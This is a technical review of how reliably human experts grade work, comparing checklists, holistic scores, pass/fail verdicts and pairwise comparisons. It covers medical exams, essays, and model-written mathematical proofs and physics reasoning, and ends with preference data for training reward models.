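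In 1998, Regehr, MacRae and colleagues compared checklists (analytic) with global ratings (holistic) in a performance examination for surgical trainees. Expert examiners' global ratings were more consistent across stations than checklist scores and had stronger evidence of validity. Adding a checklist did not make the global ratings more reliable or valid.

A year later, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues tested whether checklist scores rise with expertise. They had 14 medical students, 14 residents and 14 practising family doctors each conduct two 15-minute interviews with simulated patients. The family doctors scored significantly higher than both other groups on the global scales, but significantly lower on the checklists. This is probably because experienced doctors skip routine questions once they have enough information, and so miss the checklist points for asking them.

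These scores alone do not prove the doctors' shortcuts were harmless. The three groups did not differ significantly in diagnostic accuracy, so the claim that the checklist gave doctors too little credit relies on their greater experience and the examiners' global ratings. A confident manner may have raised those ratings. Still, the result shows that a checklist can rank people in the opposite order from expert judgement.

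Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. In 2015, Ilgen, Ma and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of assessment with simulated patients or procedures and pooled their results.

| Pooled reliability | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Between graders | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Between items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |

The review found that checklists and global ratings correlated at 0.76, and that checklists distinguished between levels of training better than earlier work had suggested. It also found that global ratings might still capture subtle aspects of expertise better. Global ratings are easier to reuse, since each new task needs its own checklist.

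The same problem can arise with compressed or unusual reasoning. Another proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 reads: "For n ≥ 2, n³ − n is six times the number of ways to choose three things from n + 1. For n = 0 and n = 1 it is zero, and changing the sign of n only changes the sign of the result." This proof is correct and complete, but it never factorises the expression or discusses divisibility by 2 and 3 separately, so a grader who applied the earlier checklist literally would mark it down.

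A holistic grader who recognises the argument in a solution can give it full credit, but may also be too generous to a solution that only looks expert. A model can leave out a step because the step is routine or because the model has no valid argument for it. The grader has to supply the missing step and check that the argument still holds, and a checklist cannot do this for a grader who doesn't know the subject well enough.

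### How to recognise a halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their men. The ratings of different qualities correlated too highly and too evenly to be believable. For one set of three raters, physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike thought that the officers' general impression of each man had influenced all the ratings. He proposed rating each quality only on its own evidence, without knowing the evidence for the others.

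Scores on different criteria can correlate highly even without a halo effect. For example, a false lemma can make a mathematical proof both incorrect and incomplete, so an accurate grader would lower both scores.

The German graders who used rating scales scored overall impression, content, style and language correctness in separate rounds, with the texts in a new random order each time. This should weaken the halo effect, but content and style correlated at 0.79 to 0.95 after correction for grader error. Content and language correctness correlated at only 0.62 to 0.65, so the graders could evidently distinguish some qualities. Good content and good style probably do go together in student writing. The graders who used the yes-or-no criteria applied all 14 to one text before moving to the next, and Schipolowski and Böhme warn that this may have produced a halo effect.

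To separate a halo effect from true correlation, a researcher can compare one person's scores on two criteria with scores from two people who each grade one of them. Treat every score as a true value plus an error. The true values on each criterion have variance τ² and correlate at r, and one grader's errors have variance σ² and correlate at ρ. Then:

Correlation when one person scores both criteria = (rτ² + ρσ²) / (τ² + σ²)

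Correlation when different people score them = rτ² / (τ² + σ²)

The second formula assumes that different people's errors are independent. If τ² = σ², r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6, then the correlation is 0.55 when one person scores both criteria and 0.25 when two people score one each. The difference of 0.30 comes from the correlation between one grader's errors on the two criteria.

Severity can cause a similar difference, because a strict grader gives low scores on every criterion. If an analyst pools scores from several graders who each graded a random share of the work, subtracting each grader's average on each criterion removes most of this effect. The comparison can also miss a halo effect that graders share. If elegant notation leads all graders to give higher scores for logic, having different people score logic and notation will not remove its influence.

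Researchers can test for this directly by making two versions of a solution that differ only in one false step and randomly assigning each grader one version. If the version with the error also gets lower scores for notation, the error has influenced a criterion it should not affect.

### Whether to give the overall score first

When one grader gives both a holistic score and criterion scores, the order may matter. In *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*, Singer and LeMahieu (2011) had teachers score 257 middle-school papers on the six-point scale that Bang studied. Some teachers gave the criterion scores first, some gave the holistic score first, and two other groups gave only one kind of score.

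| Mean score | Criteria first | Holistic first | One kind only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Ideas | 3.22 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Conventions, such as spelling | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Average of the six criteria | 3.11 | 2.86 | 2.81 |

Teachers gave higher holistic scores when they scored the criteria first. When they gave the holistic score first, it was close to the scores from teachers who gave only holistic scores. Singer and LeMahieu therefore recommend giving the holistic score first. They suggest that teachers who began with the criteria looked repeatedly for evidence of merit, and that this raised their scores. Scores for conventions did not show this effect, perhaps because teachers score conventions mostly by finding errors.

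The table also suggests that something other than a previous holistic score could explain differences between the groups. Neither the criteria-first group nor the teachers who scored only criteria had given a holistic score when they scored ideas, yet the first group gave an average of 3.22 and the second gave 2.88. Only six teachers worked criteria first, and they may simply have been more lenient. Knowing that a holistic score would follow could also have affected them. In both orders, the holistic score was about 0.1 below the average of the criteria, so the order made little difference to that gap.

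The teachers' accounts are better evidence that the scores were not independent. One teacher who gave holistic scores first said she had to remind herself that the scores did not have to match. In one recorded session, a teacher reasoned about the criteria for two pages of transcript and then gave the holistic score in one sentence. Giving the holistic score first is an easy precaution, but a study that needs independent scores should have different people give them.

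### When several criteria make a total more reliable

An analytic total can be more reliable than one score because errors on different criteria partly cancel out. How much they cancel depends on the correlation between them. If a grader's errors on k criteria each have variance σ² and every pair correlates at ρ, the variance of their sum is kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the average:

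Error variance of the mean = σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

If each criterion score has error variance σ², the average of four scores has error variance 0.25σ² when the errors are independent and 0.70σ² when they correlate at 0.6. With correlated errors, averaging therefore removes only 30% of the error variance of a single score, not 75%.

Suppose a holistic score has an error variance of 0.60σ² and the same scale and true variation as the analytic average. The analytic average is more reliable than the holistic score if the errors in the criterion scores are independent (0.25σ²), but less reliable if they correlate at 0.6 (0.70σ²). The choice of format therefore depends partly on whether graders can judge each criterion separately.

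Adding criteria reduces error only slightly when the halo effect is strong. If a grader's errors on different criteria have a correlation of 0.6, going from four criteria to eight lowers the error variance only from 0.70σ² to 0.65σ², and no number of criteria can bring it below 0.60σ². Keeping four criteria and adding a second grader whose errors are independent of the first's would halve the variance to 0.35σ².

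So far, this treats the criteria as measures of the same underlying quality. If they measure different qualities whose true values correlate at r, averaging also reduces the true variation between solutions. The reliability of the average is then:

τ²[1 + (k − 1)r] / (τ²[1 + (k − 1)r] + σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ])

If r and ρ are equal, the terms in square brackets cancel, and the average is as reliable as a single criterion. It is more reliable only if the true qualities correlate more strongly than the errors do.

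A study can easily mistake a halo effect for high reliability. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of a total from the average correlation between its parts. (It is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha.) For k criteria with equal variances and an average correlation of c, it is:

Cronbach's alpha = kc / [1 + (k − 1)c]

The calculation counts everything the criteria have in common as true quality, including errors that a single grader makes across criteria. The following table shows the case where one grader scores four criteria that all measure the same quality, and each criterion has equal true variance and error variance.

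| Correlation between errors | Actual reliability of the average | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.94 |

A stronger halo effect makes the average less reliable but raises Cronbach's alpha, which measures consistency between items. The pooled figure of 0.92 for this consistency on global rating scales in medicine should therefore be read with caution. Some of the consistency may reflect real skill, and some may come from examiners whose general impression led them to give similar ratings on every item. Scores from a second, independent grader give better evidence of reliability.

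The German figures show how even a small correlation between errors can lower the reliability of a total score. If each of the 14 criteria has a reliability of 0.46 and their true values correlate at 0.5, their sum would have a reliability of about 0.86 with independent errors. The observed figure was 0.73, which would require the errors to correlate at about 0.1. This is a rough calculation from medians, and grader severity may account for some of the correlation, but it suggests that the 14 judgements gave much less information than 14 independent ones would have.

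### Ranking work by comparative judgement

In comparative judgement, graders give only pairwise preferences, and a statistical model combines many of them into a scale. In a common version, if two pieces have qualities a and b on that scale, the chance that a grader prefers the first is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Graders choose the better of two pieces about 73% of the time when the pieces are one unit apart. As with any pairwise preference, a grader's general severity has no effect, but graders can still disagree about which qualities matter.

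Researchers usually report scale separation reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that is not due to estimation error. In Egelandsdal and Færstad's 2026 study of law examinations, *Beyond reliability* (not the simulation study of the same name), nine examiners compared 107 papers from two courses. Each paper appeared in about 15 comparisons, and reliability was 0.85 in one course and 0.89 in the other. These figures combine several examiners' judgements, so comparing them with the reliability of one grader's score would be unfair. They may also be too high, because the software increasingly paired papers of similar estimated quality, and earlier research found that such adaptive pairing can inflate this statistic.

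A meta-analysis cited in *Beyond reliability* found that the method needs 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 25 to 37 to reach 0.90. At 12 comparisons each, 500 model solutions would need 3,000 judgements, or 6,000 readings if graders read both solutions afresh every time. Having two people score each solution once would take 1,000 readings. In another study cited in the paper, five science teachers took 14 hours to compare 154 short answers, while ordinary marking took three hours.

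The law study also found a problem with validity. The rankings gave fewer than half the papers the same grade as conventional marking, although over 90% were within one grade. A reviewer examined the papers that differed by one grade. Of the 26 that did better under comparative judgement, 13 had a notably fluent style and only four were notably hard to read. Of the 25 that did worse, 17 were hard to read and none stood out for fluency. One paper with a very clear, almost schematic structure rose from a C to an A, even though two expert reviewers found its legal reasoning superficial.

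Conventional grades are an imperfect standard, and one person's review of the differences is limited evidence. But the examiners themselves said presentation had influenced them more than they intended, and some admitted to reading only parts of papers. In one course, where answers ran from 1,000 to 3,000 words, four of the five examiners took a median of about 90 seconds or less per comparison, and two of them took around 20 seconds. Nobody can check two long arguments in that time, so a ranking made this way could be reliable and still largely reflect which solutions look well organised.

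## What happens when experts grade proofs and reasoning traces

Experts who grade a model's reasoning usually agree on whether its final answer is right. They agree less on whether the argument contains an error, and much less on where the error is or what kind it is. They disagree partly because graders overlook errors and partly because they judge the same error differently.

### Six graders and 18 physics solutions

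Before labelling the 237 physics solutions in their main study, Yeadon and colleagues piloted a longer grading form. The lead author annotated nine solutions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six people then independently graded 18 other solutions, three for each of six questions. They judged whether each final answer was correct, named the first false step, rated the solution's coherence and classified the error.

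| Judgement | Agreement between pairs of graders |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 93.0% |
| Whether the reasoning contains an error | 85.9% |
| First false step, within one step | 64.3% |
| First false step, exactly | 43.4% |

In about a fifth of the pairs, the two graders chose neighbouring steps. This can happen when one step contains a false assumption and the next contains a false equation based on it. When the gap is wider, one grader has passed over a step that the other considers false. The graders' discussion showed that they disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and then abandons it. This led to the main study's rule that abandoning an approach is not in itself an error.

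The other two fields on the form, coherence and error type, provided very little information, and Yeadon and colleagues dropped both. A single coherence rating accounted for 95 of 103 judgements (92.2%). Two graders who each gave that rating to 92.2% of solutions at random would agree at least 85% of the time, so even high agreement on coherence would have meant little. Two of the error categories accounted for 74.5% of the 98 judgements of error type.

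A new criterion is useful only if solutions differ on it and graders can tell the difference. Coherence ratings differed little between solutions, probably because current models write fluently even when their physics is wrong. The first false step varied a lot, but graders often disagreed about it. Yeadon and colleagues kept that criterion and settled the disagreements case by case. Extra graders can make a disputed judgement more reliable, but they can't make a criterion informative if nearly every solution gets the same rating.

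These results come from only six questions and three strong models, all of which had to number their steps. Coherence might vary more in weaker models' work. Before adding a criterion, a designer can check whether its ratings vary by grading about 20 solutions and counting how often each rating occurs.

The pilot is also the main evidence on how well human graders agreed with each other, because almost every solution graded by humans in the main study had only one human grader (204 complete annotations of 198 solutions). The second reading came from the debate between AI models. The lead author resolved the conflicts without seeing which side had proposed which label, and set the label for 42 of the 237 solutions. Language models were consulted at this stage too, so the final labels are not purely human.

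Through close reading, the team also found that 16 of the 99 questions it examined had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. A grader who trusted those answers could have marked a correct solution wrong.

### One overall score and eight yes-or-no marks

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems, combines a holistic score with a checklist. The mathematician who wrote each problem grades the models' solutions to it. The overall score runs from 0 for no progress to 3 for a complete solution. Graders also answer eight yes-or-no questions, four about errors and four about achievements, and can choose "not sure". They do not learn which model wrote which solution until they have graded all the solutions to that problem.

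To check reliability, several people independently graded solutions to 18 of the problems, which gave 144 comparisons between pairs of graders. The overall scores were identical in 56.2% of comparisons and within one point in 89.6%, with a kappa of 0.40. Agreement on the eight marks varied widely.

| Type of mark | What graders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Whether the end result is correct | 93.7% |
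| Achievement | Whether the model understood the problem | 81.5% |
| Achievement | Whether it made useful progress | 75.9% |
| Achievement | Whether it showed mathematical insight | 68.9% |
| Error | Whether it hallucinated facts | 74.4% |
| Error | Whether it made a conceptual error | 74.0% |
| Error | Whether it made a calculation error | 70.4% |
| Error | Whether it used incorrect logic | 66.7% |

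After correcting for chance, graders agreed more on the overall score than on incorrect logic, even though their percentage agreement on the overall score was lower. The overall score has four possible values, and the published figures imply that graders would match by chance about 27% of the time. On a yes-or-no mark, they would match by chance at least 50% of the time if both say yes equally often. Agreement of 66.7% on incorrect logic therefore corresponds to a kappa of at most 0.33, compared with 0.40 for the overall score.

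Agreement on the rarer errors may look even worse after this correction. In the main results, graders marked hallucinated facts, conceptual errors and calculation errors in under 20% of each model's solutions. Two graders who each marked an error at random in 20% of solutions would agree 68% of the time. If the reliability sample had similar rates, 70.4% agreement on calculation errors would be barely better than chance. The sample may have contained more errors, which would put that figure further above chance. But the percentages also leave out all comparisons where a grader answered "not sure" or "not applicable", and some of those were probably the hardest cases.

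In both this project and the physics pilot, experts agreed well on the result but poorly on what kind of error had been made. Mathematicians can agree that a proof fails but disagree about whether the fault is a logical error or a conceptual misunderstanding. A developer who wants to know whether a new model makes fewer conceptual errors than the old one would need many graded solutions, preferably with the same graders for both models.

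Schmitt and colleagues examined the conflicting overall scores and found that the second grader had sometimes marked a sound solution wrong because the grader didn't know that a theorem cited by the model existed and applied to the problem. They argue that problem authors are much less likely to make this mistake because they know the field better. This is plausible, but the reliability figures come from comparing graders with each other, so they don't measure how accurate problem authors are.

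### Yes-or-no verdicts on 5,062 proofs

The Open Proof Corpus of Dekoninck and colleagues is much larger and uses a simpler format. Over four weeks, 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 problems, mostly from secondary-school competitions. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They labelled each proof correct or incorrect, wrote a short reason, and could comment on particular sentences. They could abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise, or mark a verdict as uncertain, which happened for fewer than 3% of proofs.

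The instructions told judges to accept any proof that would earn at least 5 out of 7 in ordinary competition marking. A small computational slip, an easily handled missing case or an obvious skipped step was acceptable. Judges had to reject a proof that left out heavy algebra, generalised from a pattern without proving it, called a step trivial when it was not immediately obvious, or cited a theorem that they could not quickly find online. The models had been told not to skip steps, so judges were to assume that a model that skipped one could not fill the gap.

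The team developed these rules with the judges in a pilot, in which four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs and asked about anything ambiguous. About 35% of the pilot proofs had two graders, compared with about 10% in the project as a whole. One experienced judge acted as coordinator and reviewed each disagreement to see whether it came from a misunderstanding, an unclear instruction or an overlooked error. If the instructions were unclear, the team revised them. The coordinator also discussed the instructions with any judge who was involved in many disagreements.

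Judges agreed on 90.4% of the doubly graded proofs. If 43% of these proofs were correct, as in the whole corpus, kappa would be about 0.80, twice the figure for overall scores in the research-level benchmark. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and changing the instructions could not have prevented these disagreements. For the reasons given earlier, the project's estimate that each judge errs 5% of the time is a minimum.

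The pass/fail format partly explains why overlooked errors were the main source of disagreement. Judges count as disagreeing only when their verdicts fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. If one judge would give a proof 7 points and another would give it 5 because of a gap, both record "correct", and the data don't show that they viewed the gap differently. The judges may therefore have weighed errors quite differently without affecting the 90.4% figure.

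These verdicts are accurate enough for some purposes. On a set of problems with numerical answers, requiring a valid proof as well as a correct answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. Random mistakes by judges are unlikely to explain a difference that large. A difference of two or three percentage points between models would be harder to interpret.

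### Whether the issue summaries influenced the judges

After judges had graded several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues added a summary of each proof by OpenAI's o4-mini to the grading page, with a list of up to four possible problems but no verdict. They prompted the model to be critical and to include doubtful issues. Judges reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors.

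To test for bias, the team asked o4-mini to judge proofs itself and checked whether its agreement with the human judges changed after the summaries were introduced. The team found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias, but the evidence does not support so strong a conclusion.

First, the test could have missed an effect large enough to matter. Suppose the judges graded 400 proofs without summaries and 4,000 with them, and o4-mini agreed with the judges about 84% of the time, close to its accuracy in the paper's main comparison of automated judges. The 95% margin of error for the change in agreement would be about 3.8 percentage points. If the summaries had led judges to switch to o4-mini's view on 3% of the 4,000 proofs, 120 verdicts would have changed, and the test would probably not have detected the effect.

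The same calculation applies to the benefit judges reported. If the summaries raised the judges' accuracy from 93% to 95%, and the judges' errors were independent of the model's, agreement with o4-mini would rise by only about 1.4 points. The lack of a significant change in agreement therefore doesn't show whether the summaries helped, hurt, or made no difference.

Second, during the project the team refined the instructions, added harder problems, and replaced one of the models that wrote the proofs. The judges also gained experience. Any of these could have offset a change caused by the summaries.

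Agreement with o4-mini is also an indirect measure of the most worrying kind of bias. A judge who relies on a list of four possible problems may read the rest of the proof less carefully and miss an error that the model also missed. A study could test for this by showing judges summaries for a random half of the proofs and including some proofs with known errors that the summaries omit. If judges miss those errors more often when they have a summary, the summaries are distracting them.

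This matters most when the labels are used to evaluate automated judges. Dekoninck and colleagues measure o4-mini's accuracy as a judge against human verdicts, some of which people reached after reading o4-mini's summaries. Any influence from the summaries could make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers recognised a similar risk in one set of experiments, where o4-mini chose the best of several proofs, and did not show graders the summaries in that set.

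### Finer scales and the seriousness of an error

Graders using a scale with more levels have to decide how serious each error is. *QEDBENCH* defines six levels, which its experts adapted to each problem.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and correct |
| 0.9 | Correct apart from one small omission, such as a minor case or an unexplained fact |
| 0.75 | One small error that does not affect the rest of the proof |
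| 0.5 | Several small errors, or a medium-sized one that affects later parts |
| 0.25 | Many small errors, or a large early one that invalidates the rest |
| 0 | No proof, or a completely wrong one |

The benchmark counts a score of 0.9 or more as a pass, so the boundary between 0.9 and 0.75 decides whether a proof passes. That boundary separates failing to explain something true from stating something false. In the flawed proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6, the third step makes a false claim that the rest of the proof does not depend on. This fits the description for 0.75, so the proof would fail. Under the Open Proof Corpus rules, a judge who deducted one point out of seven for the same error would pass it. Two graders could therefore find the same error, follow their instructions correctly and give opposite verdicts.

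Two experts graded each problem in *QEDBENCH* where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The instructions required full credit for a valid proof that used a different approach from the reference solution. This procedure should improve the final scores, but a settled score doesn't show whether the first two experts disagreed about the existence of an error or only about how many points to deduct for it.

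Experts sometimes apply their own standards even when a rubric's descriptions are detailed. *QEDBENCH* reports that its rubric permitted steps a specialist would consider trivial, but its graders often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 when a model used an advanced theorem to avoid the main derivation or assumed without justification that an object was finite. The unjustified assumption is a real logical gap, so deducting points for it is consistent with the rubric, but deducting them for a valid advanced theorem is harder to justify.

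Agreement was much lower in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026), where people graded 65 solutions to first-year university problems on a scale from 0 to 5. Three experienced students wrote the solutions and deliberately included mistakes in some. One person graded all 65, and two others graded about half each. The two independent grades for a solution were identical 32.3% of the time and within one point 72.3% of the time, and their correlation was 0.49. Most of the solutions were good, which tends to lower a correlation.

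One team member then reviewed the disagreements and produced the final grades. Both original sets correlated much better with the final grades than with each other, but Gohr and colleagues sensibly do not report those correlations. Each set had helped determine the final grades, so a high correlation would have been partly circular.

The three projects used scales with different numbers of levels. The last column below corrects for this by assuming that two graders choosing at random would pick every score equally often.

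| Study | Possible scores | Identical scores | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 2 | 90.4% | 0.81 |
| Schmitt and colleagues | 4 | 56.2% | 0.42 |
| Gohr and colleagues | 6 | 32.3% | 0.19 |

Agreement still falls as the scale gets finer, perhaps because graders have to decide more often how serious an error is. But the studies differ in the difficulty of the mathematics, the training of the graders and who wrote the proofs, so the table cannot show that the number of levels caused the decline. The correction also treats a one-point difference as complete disagreement, which penalizes the longer scales.

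In *HERA* (2026), two experts scored statements by an AI agent that runs measurements on quantum devices. Before the second expert started, the researchers recorded a prediction that the two would give the same score at least 70% of the time. The experts gave the same score on 64.8% of 145 items, with a weighted kappa of 0.383. In one case, both experts blamed poor data for a bad fit to a curve but disagreed about how much this mattered, so one ruled the statement wrong and the other ruled it partly correct.

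The experts also disagreed about which items they could judge. The first considered 24 items impossible to verify and the second 51, but only eight items were on both lists. The first expert had scored 32 of the second's 51 as correct. The 64.8% covers only items that both were willing to score, so it leaves out this disagreement. Some comparisons between conditions still came out the same with either expert. By either expert's scores, every session in which the agent had its full collection of reference material ranked above the two sessions in which it had a reduced one.

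### How far mathematicians share a standard

Research on mathematics teaching suggests that graders often apply different standards even to elementary proofs. Gohr and colleagues describe a study by Moore in which four mathematics professors graded six student proofs. The grades varied considerably, more because the professors disagreed about how serious a mistake was than because they failed to assess a proof correctly. The study is too small to show how often this happens.

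Mathematicians can also disagree about whether a proof is valid. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a short calculus argument. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. Most of those who accepted the argument did not change their minds when the researchers showed them an objection that others had raised.

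This follow-up question is a good way to tell an oversight from a difference in standards. A grader who missed an error will usually accept the objection, while one who already knew of the gap, or considers it harmless, will stand by the original verdict. By this test, most of the disagreement about the calculus argument came from different standards rather than careless reading, so a second reading would not have removed it.

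*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports different results from a single course, where graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants independently graded 30 students' answers to a five-part proof problem. The assistants chose from fixed descriptions of quality, and the two grades for each part matched 86.7% of the time for the solution and 95.3% for the writing. Grades often differed because one assistant had missed an error. An automated grader often found the right errors but graded them more harshly than the assistants did. It also lowered the grade for skipped steps that the course allowed.

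The assistants shared a rubric and knew what the course expected, while Moore's professors brought their own grading habits. The Open Proof Corpus judges also shared rules and, like the assistants, disagreed mostly because of overlooked errors. Shared rules probably prevent many disagreements about how serious an error is, but not those caused by overlooked errors. The evidence for this is indirect, since the studies also used different kinds of proof.

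Graders may also be more likely to miss errors in proofs written by models. Schmitt and colleagues observed that models often add just one false claim or convenient assumption to an otherwise careful argument. The model may confidently present it as a well-known result. Different models sometimes take the same false shortcut, so a grader who has seen it in one solution may find it more convincing in the next.

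### What discussion between graders hides

Some projects have graders discuss their disagreements before the labels become final. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 model solutions to problems in science and logic. Three people read each solution, marked the first false step, and gave the type and cause of the error. If they disagreed, they saw each other's labels and reasons and could change or defend their own. After a second round, the team kept only solutions that at least two of the three labeled the same way.

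The paper reports that all three agreed on 76.4% of the solutions. This figure measures something different from the 43.4% for pairs of graders in the physics pilot. It appears to describe labels after discussion, and it leaves out the solutions that the team discarded, about 15% of the total. If none of the discarded solutions had a unanimous label, the rate for all solutions would be about 65%. The paper is also inconsistent, because the figures for its nine subject areas average about 81%, not 76.4%.

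Sun and colleagues also discarded solutions that had a wrong final answer but in which the graders found no error. This is a reasonable way to clean the data, but those cases are also valuable evidence about the graders. If the reference answer is right, a solution that reaches a different answer must contain an error. A study can therefore get a rough rate of overlooked errors, without planting any, by counting how often graders find no error in such solutions. The study should first check the reference answers, given how many were wrong in the physics questions. Graders may also overlook errors more often than this rate suggests when the final answer is right, because a wrong answer gives them a reason to look for an error.

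When graders settle disagreements over 0–7 scores by discussion, the agreed scores can hide differences in how they weighed parts of a proof, as well as oversights. In a set of 464 proofs in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, two experts graded half of the proofs for each problem and resolved disagreements by discussion. For the main dataset, graders also had a marking scheme that allocated points to parts of each proof. When the researchers gave an automated grader a different scheme for the same problems, its scores matched the human scores less well. This suggests that a score partly reflects the particular allocation of points, although the experts did not follow their scheme strictly.

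Discussion is still worthwhile when the aim is to produce the best possible labels. A study only needs to save the original labels first, and to record whether each grader who changed a label had missed an error or had changed their mind about how serious an error was.

### Which format helps with which disagreement

| Cause of disagreement | Detection or weighing | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| One grader overlooks a false step | Detection | A second reader, with a step label or written location for each error |
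| One grader does not know a cited theorem | Detection | Graders from the right field, and time to look up references |
| Graders treat abandoned approaches differently | Weighing | A written rule on exploratory reasoning |
| Graders see the same error but give different scores | Weighing | A clear pass mark with examples, or a step label without a score |

Step labels help with detection mainly by showing what each grader found. If two graders both name step 3, they have seen the same problem, and if only one names a step, someone can ask the other about it. The physics pilot does not show that graders find more errors when they have to name a step, and their low agreement means that one person's label may be wrong. But a single overall score would have hidden most of the differences between graders.

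A yes-or-no verdict with a clear pass mark reduces the need to weigh errors but does not remove it, and it can group graders misleadingly. Of the three people who gave the divisibility proof 7, 6 and 4, the first missed the false step, the second considered it minor, and the third considered it serious. With a pass mark of 5, the first two would record "correct" and the third "incorrect". The first two would appear to agree, although only the second and third noticed the error. If each grader also had to name the first false step, the record would show that the first grader missed it and that the other two weighed it differently.

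Analytic criteria help graders detect errors when they direct attention to a particular part of the argument. A question such as "Does the solution validly prove divisibility by 2?" makes the grader return to step 3. General labels such as "incorrect logic" or "conceptual error" help less, because graders use them to classify errors they have already found. The physics pilot and the research-level benchmark both suggest that experts find this classification difficult. Specific questions can only draw attention to problems that the person who wrote them foresaw.

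A holistic score makes sense when users need to know how close an imperfect proof is to a complete one, which a verdict or a step label can't show. But the score depends on how much each grader thinks different errors should count. Describing each score level can narrow the differences between graders, but the *QEDBENCH* graders' deductions suggest that experts may still apply their own standards.

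None of these studies randomly assigned graders of model reasoning to different rubric types, so they cannot show that one format makes graders find more errors or agree more often. *QEDBENCH* compared two rubrics on the same proofs, but only with automated judges; its human experts all used the same kind of rubric. Researchers could test this directly by giving every grader the same proofs, some with known errors, and randomly assigning each grader to give a 0–7 score, answer a checklist or name the first false step. Afterwards, all the graders would list the errors they had noticed. The researchers could then compare how many known errors each group found and, separately, how much graders who found the same error differed in their scores or verdicts.

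## Overall preferences and separate ratings in preference data

To train a model on human preferences, developers usually show graders a prompt with two answers and ask which is better. They use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which predicts human judgements by giving each answer a number called a reward. They then train a language model to write answers with high rewards, or have it write many answers and keep the one with the highest reward.

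A pairwise preference is a holistic judgement. If one solution is more rigorous and the other is easier to follow, the grader has to decide which advantage matters more, and the choice does not record how the grader weighed the two. Some projects therefore also collect ratings on separate criteria.

### From a choice to a reward

The usual way to train on preferences is the Bradley–Terry method. For each pair, it calculates a loss from the reward of the chosen answer, r_c, and the reward of the rejected one, r_r:

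Loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

Here σ is the formula used in comparative judgement, which turns the difference in reward into the predicted chance that a grader makes this choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer's reward is one unit higher than the other answer's, and 1.31 if it is one unit lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss.

With ratings, developers instead train the reward model to predict the rating, usually by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. They can do this for an overall rating or for each criterion.

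### Why severity cancels and priorities do not

Suppose each grader's score for a solution is:

score = quality − severity + noise

If one grader compares solutions A and B, the difference is:

score of A − score of B = (quality of A − quality of B) + (noise for A − noise for B)

When one grader compares two responses, the grader's severity affects both scores equally, so it cancels. Suppose response A has a quality of 6 and response B has a quality of 5. Without noise, a grader with a severity of 2 would give them 4 and 3, and a grader with a severity of 0 would give them 6 and 5, so both would prefer A. But if the strict grader scored only A and the lenient one scored only B, A would get 4 and B would get 5, and B would wrongly rank higher.

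A grader's severity also cancels out when a researcher subtracts one of that grader's ratings from another. But a lenient grader may give both solutions the top rating, which hides the difference between them. A direct comparison would still let the grader choose the better one.

A grader's severity cancels out of a comparison only if it applies equally to both solutions. A grader who is strict about skipped steps but lenient about everything else will penalise whichever solution skips more. A tendency to favour the second answer shown doesn't cancel either, so a study should randomise the order.

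Differences in priorities do not cancel. Suppose graders give rigour a weight of w and clarity a weight of 1 − w:

score = w × rigour + (1 − w) × clarity − severity

Two graders agree completely on the rigour and clarity of two solutions but weigh them differently.

| | Solution A | Solution B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | 6 | 4 | |
| Clarity | 3 | 6 | |
| First grader's score (w = 0.8, severity 0) | 5.4 | 4.4 | A |
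| Second grader's score (w = 0.4, severity 0) | 4.2 | 5.2 | B |

If w is the weight a grader gives to rigour, the score for A minus the score for B is 5w − 3, so graders prefer A when w is above 0.6. Changing either grader's severity would not change the choice.

If half of all graders resemble the first and half the second, each solution will win half of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry method would then give both solutions the same reward, as it would if everyone found them equally good, even though every grader sees a difference of a full point. Separate ratings would show that the graders agree about the solutions and disagree only about priorities.

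### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate answers to general instructions on a scale of 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated answer in each of 500 pairs was also the preferred one.

| Ratings and comparison | Share of pairs |
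|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a preference in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

In the paper, the two formats disagreed about 60% of the time, but three-quarters of those disagreements involved a tie in one format. When neither format produced a tie, the preferences were opposite about a third of the time.

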